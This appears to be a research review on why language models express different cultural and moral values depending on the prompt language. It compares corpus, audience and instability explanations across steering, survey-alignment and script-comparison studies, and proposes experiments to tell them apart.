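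*Finding Culture-Sensitive Neurons in Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports mixed results for India's languages. Switching off the neurons identified with one Indian language changed accuracy on that language's questions by −3 to +4 points, and switching off the Urdu neurons raised accuracy in Tamil by 3.7 points. These effects are too small and irregular to show whether the model groups the languages under one Indian identity.

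### From facts to values

Arif and colleagues studied social norms, which are closer to values than names and drinks are. Naming the country where a scenario took place changed the models' activations least for the United States, which suggests that an American setting is the models' default. The more a country's name changed the activations, the more it improved the advice for that country (correlations of 0.49 to 0.65). Countries with similar answers in the World Values Survey also had more similar activations (correlations of 0.28 to 0.52). The models' representation of a country therefore includes some information about its values, but the study didn't compare prompt languages.

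In *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models*, Dang, Kieu and Masud (2026) turned survey topics into English dilemmas, such as whether a company should replace religious holidays with elective ones. They used the difference between the two choices to build vectors that steer a model's values directly. Steering three small models along one axis of the Inglehart-Welzel map also moved them along the other. A cue that seems to change a model's answers about religion may therefore have changed a broader group of values.

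The closest thing to a multilingual replication is by Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Values, Different Languages?*. They wrote dilemmas about twelve "Chinese Social Values", including patriotism, harmony, equality and integrity, based on topics from the Chinese newspaper *People's Daily*. In each dilemma, one option upholds the value and the other sacrifices it. Reviewers checked translations into English, Japanese, Russian, Arabic and Spanish. Four models then rated how closely the first option matched what they would choose. These are their average scores in four of the languages, with 100 as the maximum:

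| Model | Chinese | English | Japanese | Russian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 89.0 | 93.7 | 90.2 | 89.6 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 89.0 | 89.0 | 91.8 | 87.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 87.5 | 88.5 | 87.0 | 81.7 |
| Mistral-7B | 63.6 | 88.1 | 79.6 | 91.4 |

None of the models supported these values most strongly in Chinese, which counts against both the corpus and the audience explanation. The test is weak, though, because hardly anyone opposes honesty or friendliness in any language. Mistral's low score may also reflect poor Chinese. The results also depend on the rating scale. When Qwen3-8B had to choose between the two options, its support for the value was 62.6% in Chinese and 62.7% in English, whereas its ratings had differed by almost five points.

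Xu and colleagues built steering vectors from the Chinese dilemmas by taking the average activation for options that uphold a value and subtracting the average for options that sacrifice it. These vectors also increased support for the values in five other languages. This result counts against a version of the corpus explanation in which a model stores a separate set of values for each language. It fits a milder version, in which all languages share a direction for, say, patriotism, but each language's text leads the model to start from a different point along it.

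The study replicates only part of the work on names and cities. Its vectors represent a difference between choices, not between countries, and no prompt stated where the user lived, so it can't show whether writing in Chinese and saying that the user lives in China push the model in the same direction. The options that uphold a value are also generally more respectable, so the vectors may partly represent good behavior in general.

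### When the model reasons in another language

Piper saw Claude reason in English about questions asked in other languages. If a model does this with a Hindi question and then translates its conclusion, corpus effects should shrink. Audience effects could remain, because the model can still take into account that the user writes in Hindi.

*Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language* varied the input language and the reasoning language separately. Nine models read 847 stories from Reddit and 1,048 adapted from a Chinese benchmark, and judged whether the narrator had acted wrongly. Each story appeared in English and Chinese, and the models had to reason in one language or the other. The table gives the average change in the share of narrators they condemned, and the average share of individual verdicts that changed.

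| What changed | Reddit: share condemned | Reddit: verdicts changed | Chinese benchmark: share condemned | Chinese benchmark: verdicts changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language of the story | 3.5 points | 18.3% | 3.3 points | 16.1% |
| Language of the reasoning | 7.2 points | 17.8% | 6.9 points | 13.1% |

Changing the story's language altered at least as many verdicts as changing the reasoning language. But those changes largely canceled out, and the models didn't shift in a common direction. Sensitivity to wording would produce this pattern. Reasoning in Chinese had a more consistent effect, generally making the models more lenient.

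Both the corpus explanation and the speaker version of the audience explanation could account for that consistent effect, because the instruction to reason in Chinese began with "You are a native Chinese speaker", which assigns the model a persona. One model, reading and reasoning in Chinese, defended a couple who had told their guests not to shower together, on the grounds that doing so would be awkward in Chinese families. Nothing in the Reddit story suggests that the family is Chinese.

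A small follow-up replaced the persona with an instruction to answer in Chinese but keep the moral standards the model would apply in English. The share of verdicts that differed from those given under an ordinary English prompt fell from 50.0% to 36.7% for ERNIE, from 28.6% to 25.0% for Qwen and from 11.5% to 7.7% for Claude. So the persona is probably not the only cause, but with 30 stories, the drops for Qwen and Claude amount to about one story each.

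Some models also ignored the instructions about which language to reason in. ERNIE, which showed the largest effect of reasoning language, rarely reasoned in English about stories in Chinese. Among the six models that complied more than 90% of the time, the reasoning language shifted the share of condemned narrators by 5.2 points and the story language shifted it by 3.5. The gap between the two effects was much larger in the full group.

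Won and Hu's results suggest the opposite, since most of the drop in confrontational advice came from the language of the question, even when the models answered in English. But the study controlled only the language of the answer, so a model could have reasoned in Korean before answering in English. *One Model, Many Morals* found that the moral considerations in models' reasoning varied little between languages in the early and middle steps and more towards the end. This would fit an effect that builds up as the model writes.

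Forcing a model to reason in a particular language can also make it reason worse:

- *Crosslingual Reasoning through Test-Time Scaling* (2025) reports that the method that made a mainly English-trained model comply almost perfectly also gave the lowest accuracy.
- In *MET* (2026), forcing Qwen3-4B to reason in the user's language lowered its score on a moral reasoning test by 2.17 on average, although the languages of the question and answer stayed the same.
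- A model trained to reason in Japanese did worse on both Japanese and translated English tests of social judgment in *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages* (2026), which suggests a general loss of ability rather than a move towards Japanese values.

The lenient verdicts could partly reflect less careful reasoning. The Chinese reasoning was only about a quarter as long as the English, though Chinese needs fewer characters to say the same thing. Using English also affects the reasoning. *The Reasoning Lingua Franca* (2025) reports that models generally reason better in English but sometimes make mistakes when they translate the question.

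*Language Matters* (2025) changed the language of the model's reasoning without assigning it a persona. It kept the questions in English and supplied the first words of the reasoning in another language, so that the model would continue in that language. However, its questions tested knowledge of cultures, not the model's own verdicts. The method also controls only the text a model writes. The steering experiments suggest that a model writing its reasoning in Chinese may still rely on internal representations that it also uses in English.

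## Do the shifts match what speakers of the language believe?

The three explanations also predict different directions for the language effect. If the corpus explanation is right, answers should move towards what people write in the language. If the audience explanation is right, they should move towards what the model takes speakers of the language to believe or want, including any stereotypes it has learned. The instability explanation predicts no consistent direction.

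Researchers usually test whether the shifts have a direction by comparing a model's answers with a value survey. What people write, what they believe and what a model predicts they believe often match, but not always. In the World Values Survey, Chinese respondents report much more trust in institutions than the world average. But when Wedgwood and colleagues asked GPT-5.4, in Chinese, to predict how someone from China would answer, it did not predict this higher trust. Chinese state media, which praise the country's institutions, would have been a better guide to the survey answers than the model's predictions.

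Waight and colleagues found that Chinese prompts produce more favorable answers about China. If models gave such answers because they predict that Chinese users trust their institutions, GPT-5.4 should have forecast high trust, but it did not. This favors the corpus explanation, though only weakly, because Waight and colleagues tested older models and the trust questions cover more than the government.

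Agreement with a survey can't by itself show which explanation is right. Both the corpus and the audience explanation predict it wherever the text in a language, its speakers' beliefs and the stereotype of those speakers coincide. Agreement can also arise by accident. Suppose a model rates its approval of something at 95 out of 100 in English. Almost any rewording that changes the rating will lower it, so if speakers of the other language average 60, the change will look like an adaptation to them.

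The surveys have translation problems too. *LLMs and Cultural Values* points out that the English version of the World Values Survey uses the phrase "having casual sex". The German version describes intercourse with frequently changing partners in fleeting relationships, and the Arabic version describes sex outside marriage. German and Egyptian respondents may therefore differ partly because they were asked different questions.

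### The overall lean and the movement between languages

A model can be far from its users' views in every language and still move towards them when the language changes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model rates the acceptability of divorce at 80 out of 100 in English and 70 in Arabic, and that Arabic-speaking respondents average 25. The gap in Arabic is 45 points, which has two parts:

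70 − 25 = (80 − 25) + (70 − 80) = 55 − 10

The 55-point gap comes from a lean that the model already has in English. The −10 change is the language effect, so only it can help explain why answers depend on language. A researcher who measures only the gap will find that the model misrepresents Arabic speakers but miss that it also adapts to them, which shows up only in the change.

The best evidence for a shared lean comes from *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026), which compared models with 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday requests to a chatbot and chose between several replies to each. For most requests, one reply expressed one end of a value contrast, another the opposite end, and a third was balanced. The main contrasts were traditional versus secular values and survival versus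 self-expression, the two axes of the Inglehart-Welzel map.

The researchers then had 21 models write their own answers to the same requests, and GPT-4o judged each answer against the balanced reply. In English, every model's average position was almost always on the secular and self-expression side. Those positions matched only 41% of people's preferences, which varied widely within every country and centered near the balanced reply.

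The models lean this way even though they can produce replies that reflect other values. When they gave four ordinary replies to a request, at least one was traditional only 15% of the time, compared with 60% when the researchers asked for four replies representing diverse values.

This study mainly measures the models' lean, but it also gives some evidence of how that lean changes with language. In French, Italian and Portuguese, the models leaned the same way, though less strongly. In Hindi, some of them shifted towards traditional and survival values, which brought them closer to Indian preferences. But a weaker lean would also bring them closer to preferences in the other countries, because people's preferences generally centered near the balanced reply. The better fit in Hindi therefore doesn't show that the models had adapted to Indians in particular.

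The models in *LLMs and Cultural Values* stayed closest to the values of the Netherlands, Germany, the United States and Japan, even when the prompt language changed, so the lean is not simply American. They were fairly neutral on most subjects and progressive on some, such as social tolerance. A model that often picks the middle of the scale will resemble any country whose average is near the middle, so closeness to a country doesn't prove that the model learned its values from there. Negru and colleagues found mostly insignificant differences between English and Chinese, and likewise suspect that a common profile is the reason.

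### A lean that depends on the subject

Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026), in *Multilingual large language models and cultural diversity*, show that the lean varies by topic. They asked GPT-4o-mini to rate how justifiable 13 actions are from 1 to 10, using the wording that survey interviewers had used in each country. The model answered each question ten times in each language. For countries surveyed in several languages, the researchers weighted the model's answers by each language's share of interviews.

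| Subject | Actions | The model compared with survey respondents |
|---|---|---|
| Civic rules | Wrongly claiming benefits, dodging fares, cheating on taxes, taking bribes | Condemns them more strongly in almost every country |
| Personal and bioethical questions | Homosexuality, abortion, divorce, euthanasia, casual sex | Close to Western levels of acceptance everywhere |
| Social order | Death penalty, suicide, prostitution | More accepting than people outside the West, mixed within it |
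| Political violence | Political violence | Generally more accepting, with larger differences between countries |

One passage in the paper describes the model as more restrictive than people outside the West on personal and bioethical questions. That conflicts with the paper's main finding, since Western respondents are more accepting on these questions and the model's answers cluster around theirs.

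The model's answers varied by language, but languages with similar answers did not clearly belong to the same families. The answers matched speakers' beliefs best for English-speaking and Western European countries. Vicario and colleagues also found that the model made Western and non-Western countries look more alike than they are, and tended to make countries within each group look slightly more different.

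Some of this convergence comes from the design. Spain and Mexico get nearly the same model score because the survey used Spanish for almost everyone in both countries, and Britain and Kenya get similar scores because 86% of the Kenyan interviews were in English. The scores within each pair could not differ much, however accurately the model represented each country. These pairs make the overall pattern look stronger, but they can't account for all of it.

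The results for personal and bioethical questions are hard to explain by text alone, unless texts in very different languages agree on homosexuality and divorce much more than speakers of those languages do. Post-training that teaches one position in every language is a simpler explanation. The spread on political violence, which was measured with a single question, looks more like instability. Vicario and colleagues suggest that the answer depends heavily on what kind of violence the model takes the question to mean.

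### Do the changes go in the right direction?

For each question, Wedgwood and colleagues calculated how far the model's plain English answer was from the survey responses, then changed the prompt and subtracted the new answer's distance. A positive result means the answer moved closer to people's views. The result can't exceed the size of the shift, and it equals the shift only if the answer moves straight towards the survey responses.

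| Model | Size of shift, language only | Movement towards people's views, language only | Movement towards people's views, forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.137 | −0.005 | 0.073 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.105 | −0.010 | 0.019 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.128 | 0.012 | 0.075 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.128 | −0.034 | 0.034 |

Changing the language changed the models' answers, but rarely brought them closer, on average, to those of the language's speakers. Only Gemini's answers moved closer, and the net movement was less than a tenth of the maximum possible. The other three models' answers moved slightly further away, which is what random shifts would tend to produce, so this result fits the instability explanation.

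This result is also hard to reconcile with the audience explanation. The forecasts show that the models can predict to some extent what people in these countries believe, especially about religion. If a Hindi prompt made a model answer as it predicts Indians would, this ability should have improved the fit. Perhaps the language of the prompt doesn't lead the models to answer as any particular group would, or perhaps it does so only on some subjects and the effect doesn't show in the average.

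A mismatch between the shifts and Hindi speakers' beliefs would be weaker evidence against the corpus explanation, because Hindi text may express different attitudes from those of Hindi speakers. But nobody measured the attitudes in the text, so the corpus explanation could fit a shift in any direction.

Earlier studies mostly found the same thing. *LLMs and Cultural Values* reviews this work and describes a test of five models in 35 languages, each closely tied to one country. Only GPT-4o's answers correlated significantly with people's, and only on individualism and in widely used languages. However, another study, which covered 25 languages, found that the differences between a model's answers in different languages correlated with differences between human populations.

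### Does better command of a language help?

Models may fail to reflect speakers' values because they don't know the language well enough. In *Multilingual != Multicultural*, Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale (2025) tested this with three Gemma models and three OpenAI models, in English, Danish, Dutch and Portuguese. They asked each model to imagine surveying ten random people on a topic and write the responses. GPT-3.5 labeled each response as for or against. The researchers then correlated the share of responses in favor on each topic with the share in real surveys.

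Better language skills don't reliably bring a model's answers closer to a population's. Among the Gemma models, those with better language skills fitted the surveys better in all four languages. Among OpenAI's models, the relationship was positive and significant only in English, and in Dutch the more skilled models fitted worse.

Consistency mattered more. Models fitted the surveys better if they gave similar results when asked about a topic again. This is partly because random noise lowers the correlation with anything. If two runs of a model correlate at 0.25, for example, its correlation with a survey can't normally exceed the square root of that, 0.5.

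The highest fit was about 0.4, while most pairs of countries in the survey had correlations between 0.7 and 0.95. A model that always returned American survey results would therefore have fitted Denmark and Brazil much better than any of these models did. Much of the poor fit must come from noise or from modeling people in general poorly, and little of it can be specifically cultural.

Rystrøm and colleagues chose Danish and Dutch because each is spoken mainly in one country. They reasoned that Dutch prompts should produce Dutch values if values come from pretraining text, and American values if they come from mostly English post-training. Five of the six models were closer to American values than to local ones in Dutch, compared with three in Danish and none in Portuguese. The amount of text doesn't explain this order, since far more Dutch than Danish is available online.

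These comparisons don't separate a model's lean from any shift between languages, because they show where its answers end up in each language and not how far they moved. The method also captures the model's predictions of what other people think. If its simulated Dutch respondents sound American, the model could still be adapting its answers to a Dutch audience, but using inaccurate predictions of what that audience believes.

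### Moral judgments and the texts behind them

*One Model, Many Morals* uses judgments of moral dilemmas instead of opinion surveys. In one of its datasets, speakers of six languages had judged dilemmas in their own language. Thirteen open models matched these judgments best in English, averaging 0.75 out of 1. They scored between 0.57 and 0.63 in Russian, Chinese and Spanish, but only 0.47 in Arabic and 0.32 in Hindi. These scores partly measure language ability, because a model that misunderstands a Hindi dilemma will score low whatever its values.

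A second dataset gives a cleaner comparison because it used the same dilemmas and the same judgments by Chinese annotators for every language. Russian scored highest, at 0.51, and English scored slightly higher than Chinese. If Chinese prompts made models judge as Chinese people do, Chinese should have come first, especially since all the other versions were machine-translated.

The models' reasons also tended to be similar across languages. In an analysis of Qwen3.5-27B's explanations, the model reasoned most often from consequences in every language except Hindi, where it reasoned most often from duty. Another model classified the explanations, and it agreed less closely with a human expert in Hindi than in English.

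The researchers then looked for the texts behind such explanations, using OLMo 2 32B, a model whose training data are public. They searched its training documents for exact matches to phrases in its answers. Only about 3% of the tokens in its English answers were part of a match, and the share was similarly low in other languages. The researchers conclude that the model generalizes from its training text instead of copying it.

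This is consistent with the corpus explanation, under which models reproduce attitudes but not necessarily sentences. A model could learn the view that divorce is shameful from thousands of differently worded articles and then express it in new words.

The matching documents were mostly in the language of the answer. Among those with a web address, the share was 89% for Chinese answers and 85% for Spanish ones. A match in the same language is almost inevitable, since a Chinese phrase can hardly match a Spanish page. More informatively, the documents that matched Chinese, Hindi and Russian answers came mostly from the corresponding cultural region, so text from those regions was at least available to the model. The researchers acknowledge that a match doesn't show that a document caused a judgment.

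### Hindi as an exception

Hindi also stood out in the ten-country study by Jeripity Venkata, which rated advice from 1 (collectivist) to 5 (individualist). When users didn't state a country, the average rating was between 3.90 and 4.17 for eight of the nine countries outside the United States. For the ninth, India, the prompts were in Hindi and the average was 3.15.

Weaker post-training in Hindi could leave the model with more of the attitudes found in Hindi text. That would explain the low rating, but not why English prompts that said "I am from India" got almost the same rating, 3.05. The audience explanation accounts for both ratings. However, each figure averages only 30 replies, and the judges knew in both cases that the user was Indian.

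The direction of the shift agrees with the study's survey benchmark, which puts India near the collectivist end at 2.08. Here the model's advice might have been similar whether it drew on Hindi text, a stereotype or accurate information about Indian opinion.

### The Japanese reversal

The stereotype of Japan seems to differ from what Japanese people believe. Models gave users in most countries advice that was more individualist than the survey benchmarks, but their advice to Japanese users was 0.43 points more collectivist. Jeripity Venkata concludes that the models had learned an outdated image of Japan as hierarchical and group-minded.

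The models treated Japanese users as fairly group-minded when told their country. The average rating was 3.90 in Japanese with no country stated, 3.63 in Japanese with the country and 3.50 in English with the country. The audience explanation predicts that naming the country brings out a stereotype more strongly than the language does. But the average was also 3.50 for Chinese and Mexican users in English with the country stated, so the advice wasn't distinctively Japanese.

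The reversal therefore depends on Japan's high survey benchmark of 4.07, which has serious problems. The study labels question Q71 as deference to authority and Q75 as gender roles. In the survey's own catalog, Q71 covers confidence in the government (World Values Survey, 2024, United States entry) and Q75 covers confidence in universities (World Values Survey, 2023, Germany entry). The study also uses Q45 for divorce and Q31 for obedience, whereas Wedgwood and colleagues class Q45 under traditional authority and Q31 under gender equality. Together, these four questions supply the benchmark for eight of the ten dilemmas.

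The scores suggest that the data are wrong, though the error might be only in the labels. China gets 1.00 on Q71, the most collectivist score possible, and Mexico gets 5.00. That gap would be strange if the question were about deference to authority, but natural if Chinese respondents trust their government and Mexicans don't.

Japan's benchmark is also 5.00 for four of the dilemmas, including both on marriage, so no advice on those could count as too individualist. A national average reaches the end of a scale only if everyone gives the most extreme answer, so the scores probably rank countries against one another, which makes it meaningless to subtract them from a judge's rating of advice.

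The −0.43 figure is poor evidence that models misjudge the Japanese, but the stereotype account may still be right. Models clearly can be wrong about a population. GPT-5.4's forecasts, for example, overestimated how optimistic Argentinians and Colombians are about science and technology.

### Arabic and Chinese ratings of homosexuality

*Do frontier LLMs still express different values in different languages?*, a small test from March 2026, asked two OpenAI models (GPT-5.4 and its mini version) and two Anthropic models (Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6) to rate topics from 0 to 100 by how important and positive they are for society. Each model received each prompt 20 times in each of four languages, but Sonnet 4.6 refused every Hindi prompt.

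When prompted in Arabic, the models generally rated homosexuality, premarital sex and abortion lower, and Islam, Christianity and religion in general higher. Ratings of gender equality, democracy and free speech changed less. The test measured how ratings changed between languages, but didn't compare the ratings with a survey of speakers' beliefs.

Chance probably didn't cause such a coherent pattern. An awkward translation of the shared instruction might push every rating up or down, but it wouldn't easily raise ratings for religion while lowering those for abortion. The wording of individual topics could still matter, since Arabic has both neutral and derogatory words for homosexuality.

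Both the corpus and the audience explanation predict the Arabic pattern, because religious attitudes are common in Arabic text and commonly associated with Arabic speakers. The higher ratings for Christianity may slightly favor the corpus explanation. Tailoring answers to please a user presumed to be Muslim would be less likely to raise those ratings, whereas training on Arabic text that is favorable to faith in general could raise the ratings of both Islam and Christianity.

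The Chinese results are more surprising. GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 rated homosexuality relatively highly in Chinese, although surveys generally find much less acceptance of it in China than in Western Europe. If the models had inferred a stereotypical, socially conservative Chinese user, the rating would have been lower. The audience explanation works only if they inferred a different kind of user, such as a young, educated city dweller who uses an American chatbot.

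The corpus explanation needs a similar assumption, perhaps that people who write about homosexuality in Chinese are more sympathetic than the population as a whole, particularly those who use the neutral term a translator would choose. A simpler possibility is that one word in the Chinese prompt raises the rating in both models, and repeating the same prompt twenty times can't rule that out.

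## Experiments that could separate the three explanations

The three explanations often predict the same answers, but their predictions differ when researchers vary the wording, the apparent writer or the training text. The table shows what the simplest form of each explanation predicts, using the accommodation version of the audience explanation.

| Experiment | Corpus explanation | Audience explanation | Instability explanation |
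|---|---|---|---|
| Several wordings in each language | Languages differ more than wordings do | Languages differ more than wordings do | Languages differ no more than wordings do |
| Clues to the writer that conflict with the language | Answers follow the language | Answers follow the clues | Answers shift in no consistent direction |
| One language, several stated countries | Country matters little | Answers follow the country | No consistent pattern |
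| One stated country, several languages | Answers follow the language | Language matters little | No consistent pattern |
| Same language in another script | Answers differ where the texts in the two scripts differ | Answers differ until the user's country is stated | Small shifts in both directions |
| The model's guess about the writer | Doesn't predict answers within one language | Predicts answers within one language | Doesn't predict answers |
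| Swapped internal representation of the user | Answers stay the same | Answers suit the new user | Any equally large disturbance has a similar effect |
| Opposite values planted in two languages | Each language keeps its value, even with anonymous writers | Values follow the writers | Answers don't follow the planted values |
| Value-laden text added in one language | Answers shift mainly in that language | Answers shift if the text changes what the model associates with an audience | Neutral text has a similar effect |
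| Before and after post-training | The language effect exists before and shrinks after | The language effect grows | The language effect never exceeds the effect of wording |

A real model may fit more than one column, so most of these experiments measure how much each process contributes.

### Wordings and repeated runs

Researchers could write ten versions of each question in each language, run every version several times, and compare how much the answers differ between languages with how much they differ between wordings in the same language. If the two differences are about equal, there is no separate language effect for the corpus and audience explanations to explain. If the differences between languages are several times as large, and in the same direction on most questions, the instability explanation is wrong about that model.

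Existing studies use parts of this design. Jeripity Venkata used one wording and one run per prompt, so the noise can't be estimated. Labat and colleagues varied the format but not the wording. Asseri and Asseri sent JEV each prompt 30 times in each of eight request formats, collecting 288,000 answers. Repeated answers to the same prompt had an average standard deviation of only 0.03 on a five-point scale, so thirty runs were hardly more informative than one.

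The request format mattered much more. Without a persona, JEV answered more like its American personas than its Saudi personas in 15 of 16 combinations of language and format. The exception was an Arabic prompt that asked, in the third person, which answer a respondent would choose. JEV's answers to that prompt fell about halfway between the two sets of personas. A researcher who used only this format could have concluded that Arabic brings out Saudi values.

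Most of the budget should therefore go towards new wordings. Native speakers should write them independently in each language, so that they don't all share the quirks of a single translation.

### Clues that conflict with the language

An American learning Hindi might write to a chatbot in Hindi with mistakes that only an English speaker would make. If the model adapts to its audience, its advice should suit an American. If it reproduces the attitudes in Hindi text, its advice should resemble the advice it gives other people who write in Hindi.

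The reverse experiment is easier because English learners' mistakes are well documented. The prompt stays in English and only the mistakes vary. *RILEC* (2026), a collection of over 18,000 sentences with errors typical of Russian speakers, notes that Russian learners often leave out articles, while French and Spanish learners confuse "have" and "be". Russian and Spanish learners both tend to misuse "will" after "if", so a prompt needs several kinds of mistake to point to one language. Language models can also produce such mistakes on request. *How Important is 'Perfect' English for Machine Translation Prompts?* (2025) gives the example of a Polish beginner who writes "Translejt de following lajn".

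Before testing values, researchers should check that the model recognizes the clue. *The Impact of Editorial Intervention on Detecting Native Language Traces* (2026) provides a suitable test, in which a model reads an essay and picks the writer's native language from nine options. The essays also exist in versions that a model has corrected or paraphrased, which could serve as a control with the same content but weaker clues.

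If the model identifies a writer as Russian but gives the same advice it gives others, that counts against the audience explanation. A change in the advice is harder to interpret, because mistakes may also suggest a young or poorly educated writer, or make the question harder to understand. Prompts with the same number of mistakes, but ones typical of German speakers, would control for this. If Russian and German mistakes change the advice in the same way, the model is responding to bad English rather than nationality.

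### One language in several countries, several languages in one country

With Spanish or Arabic, researchers can change the user's country while keeping the language the same. Wedgwood and colleagues have suitable questions and survey answers for Egypt, Jordan and Morocco in Arabic, for Argentina, Colombia and Mexico in Spanish, and for Great Britain, Kenya and the United States in English. Researchers would still need to add the missing combinations of country and language, such as English prompts from Egyptians.

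The closest published version is *The Alignment Veto* (Zahraei, Tur and colleagues, 2025), which tested 26 models on 864 survey questions about 16 countries in the Middle East and North Africa, in English and in the local language. All 14 Arabic-speaking countries got identical answers on 66.5% of the questions when the prompts were in Arabic, compared with 46.5% when they were in English. Naming the country therefore made less difference in Arabic, whereas the simplest audience explanation predicts an equal difference in both languages.

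Zahraei and colleagues also searched inside three models for patterns of activity tied to particular languages or countries. One pattern appeared for nearly every Arabic prompt, whichever country the prompt named, but no pattern picked out a single country well. They conclude that the language overwhelms the signal from the country.

This is evidence against the audience explanation, but it isn't decisive. The prompts assigned personas or asked for forecasts, but didn't describe the user. Most of the models are also weaker in Arabic than in English, so they may give a generic answer when they can't identify what is distinctive about Sudan. ALLaM-7B, a model trained specifically for Arabic, gave identical answers much less often (22.6%), which fits this interpretation.

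Researchers could replace the stated country with a dialect, which is how users would normally reveal where they come from, but dialects don't match national borders. *Cultural Benchmarking of LLMs in Standard and Dialectal Arabic Dialogues* (2026) found that software labeled replies meant for the United Arab Emirates as general Gulf Arabic, and that Saudi Arabia has several major varieties of Arabic.

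The opposite arrangement keeps the country the same and changes the language. The World Values Survey interviewed Singaporeans in Chinese, English and Malay, and Ukrainians in Russian and Ukrainian. Researchers need countries with more than one interview language to separate language from country, but *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) left them out because it aimed to match each language with one country.

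If a model answers Singaporeans differently in Malay and Chinese, that counts against the version of the audience explanation in which only nationality matters. But Malay speakers in Singapore are mostly Muslim and Chinese speakers mostly aren't, so the model could be adapting to religion. The survey records the interview language, so researchers can check how much the two groups actually differ. Stating the user's religion as well as their country would control for religion more directly.

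### The same language in another script

Software can convert a Chinese prompt from Simplified characters (used in mainland China, Singapore and Malaysia) to Traditional characters (used in Taiwan, Hong Kong and Macau) without changing a word. If a model answers the two versions differently, translation can't be the cause. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) predicted that the choice of script might signal a user's origin and change a model's answers about Taiwan.

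Ko (2026), in *Uncensored Is Not Unbiased*, tested this prediction. Ko, a member of Taiwan's legislature, used 16 pairs of statements about Taiwan's status. One statement in each pair agreed with the constitutional position of Taiwan's government and the other with Beijing's. A score of +1 means that the model always affirms the first and rejects the second, and −1 means the reverse. These are the scores for compressed versions of two open models:

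| Model | Traditional | Simplified | English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 3.5 Bolt (Nvidia, United States) | +0.58 | +0.05 | +0.57 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next (Alibaba, China) | −0.07 | −0.36 | −0.15 |

Bolt's probability of agreeing when the prompt stated that Taiwan is part of the People's Republic of China was 0.91 in Simplified characters and 0.06 in Traditional ones. Older results also differed by script. *Analysis of LLM Bias* (2025) reports that GPT-4o labeled 5.00% of DeepSeek-R1's answers as biased against the United States when the prompts were in Simplified Chinese, 2.42% in Traditional Chinese and 0.42% in English.

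Random sensitivity to small changes would push some of Ko's 16 pairs towards Taipei and others towards Beijing. The average gap for Bolt is 0.53, with a 95% interval from 0.35 to 0.73, which is good evidence against the instability explanation, at least for Taiwan. Poor comprehension of Simplified characters is not the cause either. On similar statements about Japan, New Zealand and South Korea, the models scored at least 0.92 in both scripts. *RegioZH* (2026) also found that converting the script barely changed how well models understood regional Chinese texts, except for those from Hong Kong. The statements about other countries are weak evidence about instability, though, because a model that is nearly certain of an answer will hardly change it for any reason.

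Both the corpus and the audience explanation predict that a model's answers will differ between Simplified and Traditional Chinese. Ko examined 740,000 Chinese web documents and found terms typical of Beijing's position in 14.5% of the Simplified documents that mentioned Taiwan, compared with 3.9% of the Traditional ones. On general domains such as .com, the figures were 13.9% and 3.8%. The texts therefore differ as the corpus explanation requires, but a person who writes in Simplified characters is also probably from the mainland, so the audience explanation could also account for a difference in answers.

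Another result slightly favors the corpus explanation. Ko replaced "Taiwan" with "the Republic of China (Taiwan)", the name Taiwan's government uses. This name suggests a Taiwanese writer, yet the gap for Bolt fell only from 0.53 to 0.49. For the statement about belonging to the People's Republic, the new name lowered the probability of agreement in Simplified characters from 0.91 to 0.23. The familiar sentence may have triggered a formula common in mainland text, although the new name could also have served partly as a clue to the writer.

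Researchers could separate the two explanations by varying the script independently of the user's stated location, for example by writing "I am from Taiwan" in Simplified characters. Ko came close with a modified version of Qwen, reducing the gap to 0.02 with four sentences of background instructions that placed the user in Taiwan. But Ko also told the model that Taiwan is a sovereign state, which gave it the answers. Repeating the test with only the sentence about the user would show whether the script still affects the answers once the model is told where the user is.

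Other languages with two scripts make less suitable tests. Many Indians write Hindi in Latin letters, but *Script Gap* (2025) found that models did 8.6% worse on average at sorting medical messages in Latin letters than in the Indian script. Models may also process the two forms quite differently. *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* (2026) reports that the two forms activate largely separate language-related units, although *The Latin Substrate* (2026) cites work that found substantial overlap between scripts.

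Serbian could be a useful exception, because people in Serbia use both Cyrillic and Latin letters. The script is a weak clue to the user's country, so a difference in values between the two scripts would be harder to explain by nationality. The script might still hint at the user's age or politics.

### Asking the model who is writing

If the audience explanation is right, the model's guess about the user should predict its answer even among prompts in the same language. For example, if a model guesses that some people who write in Spanish are Mexican and others are Spaniards, it should give the two groups different advice. If the advice depends only on the language, the guess should make no difference.

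*DAIQ* (2025) reports that models guess demographic traits from a single question, and that how often they do so is stable across runs and temperature settings. Measuring the guess that affects the answer is harder. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) used names, dialect, earlier conversations and explicit labels to indicate the same groups, and its conclusions varied with the clue.

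Asking the model directly rarely reveals its guess about the user, but Neplenbroek and colleagues also tried a method that needs only the model's probabilities. They added "I think the race of this user is" to the conversation and checked which group had the highest probability of coming next. Researchers could replace "race" with "country" in this experiment. They should do this in a copy of the conversation, because mentioning nationality could change the answer.

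A correlation between the model's guess about the user and its answer doesn't prove that one causes the other. A question about arranged marriage may make the model guess that the user is Indian and separately lead it to discuss family duties. Asking the same question about values after different introductions reduces this problem, but only changing the guess itself can remove it.

### Swapping the model's representation of the user

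With an open model, researchers can leave a Hindi prompt unchanged and replace the internal signal for an Indian user with the one for a Swedish user. If the audience explanation is right, the advice should match what the model tells Swedes in English. If the model's stated guess about the user's country changes to Sweden but the advice doesn't change, that would be evidence against the audience explanation.

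Neplenbroek and colleagues have steered models towards a user's race, gender, age or social class, and Veselovsky and colleagues have steered them towards a country. Neither team tested whether steering removes a language effect on values. Ko tried something similar with a version of Bolt that other developers had modified to stop it refusing requests. Ko calculated the average difference between the model's activations for prompts about Taiwan in Traditional and Simplified characters, then added it while the model answered in Simplified characters.

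The calculated direction distinguished the two scripts well, even for statements that Ko hadn't used to find it. But adding it at ordinary strengths changed the gap of 0.39 between the scripts by no more than 0.02, and at a very high strength the model also got worse at the questions about other countries. Being able to read information from a model's activations therefore doesn't show that the model uses it in that form.

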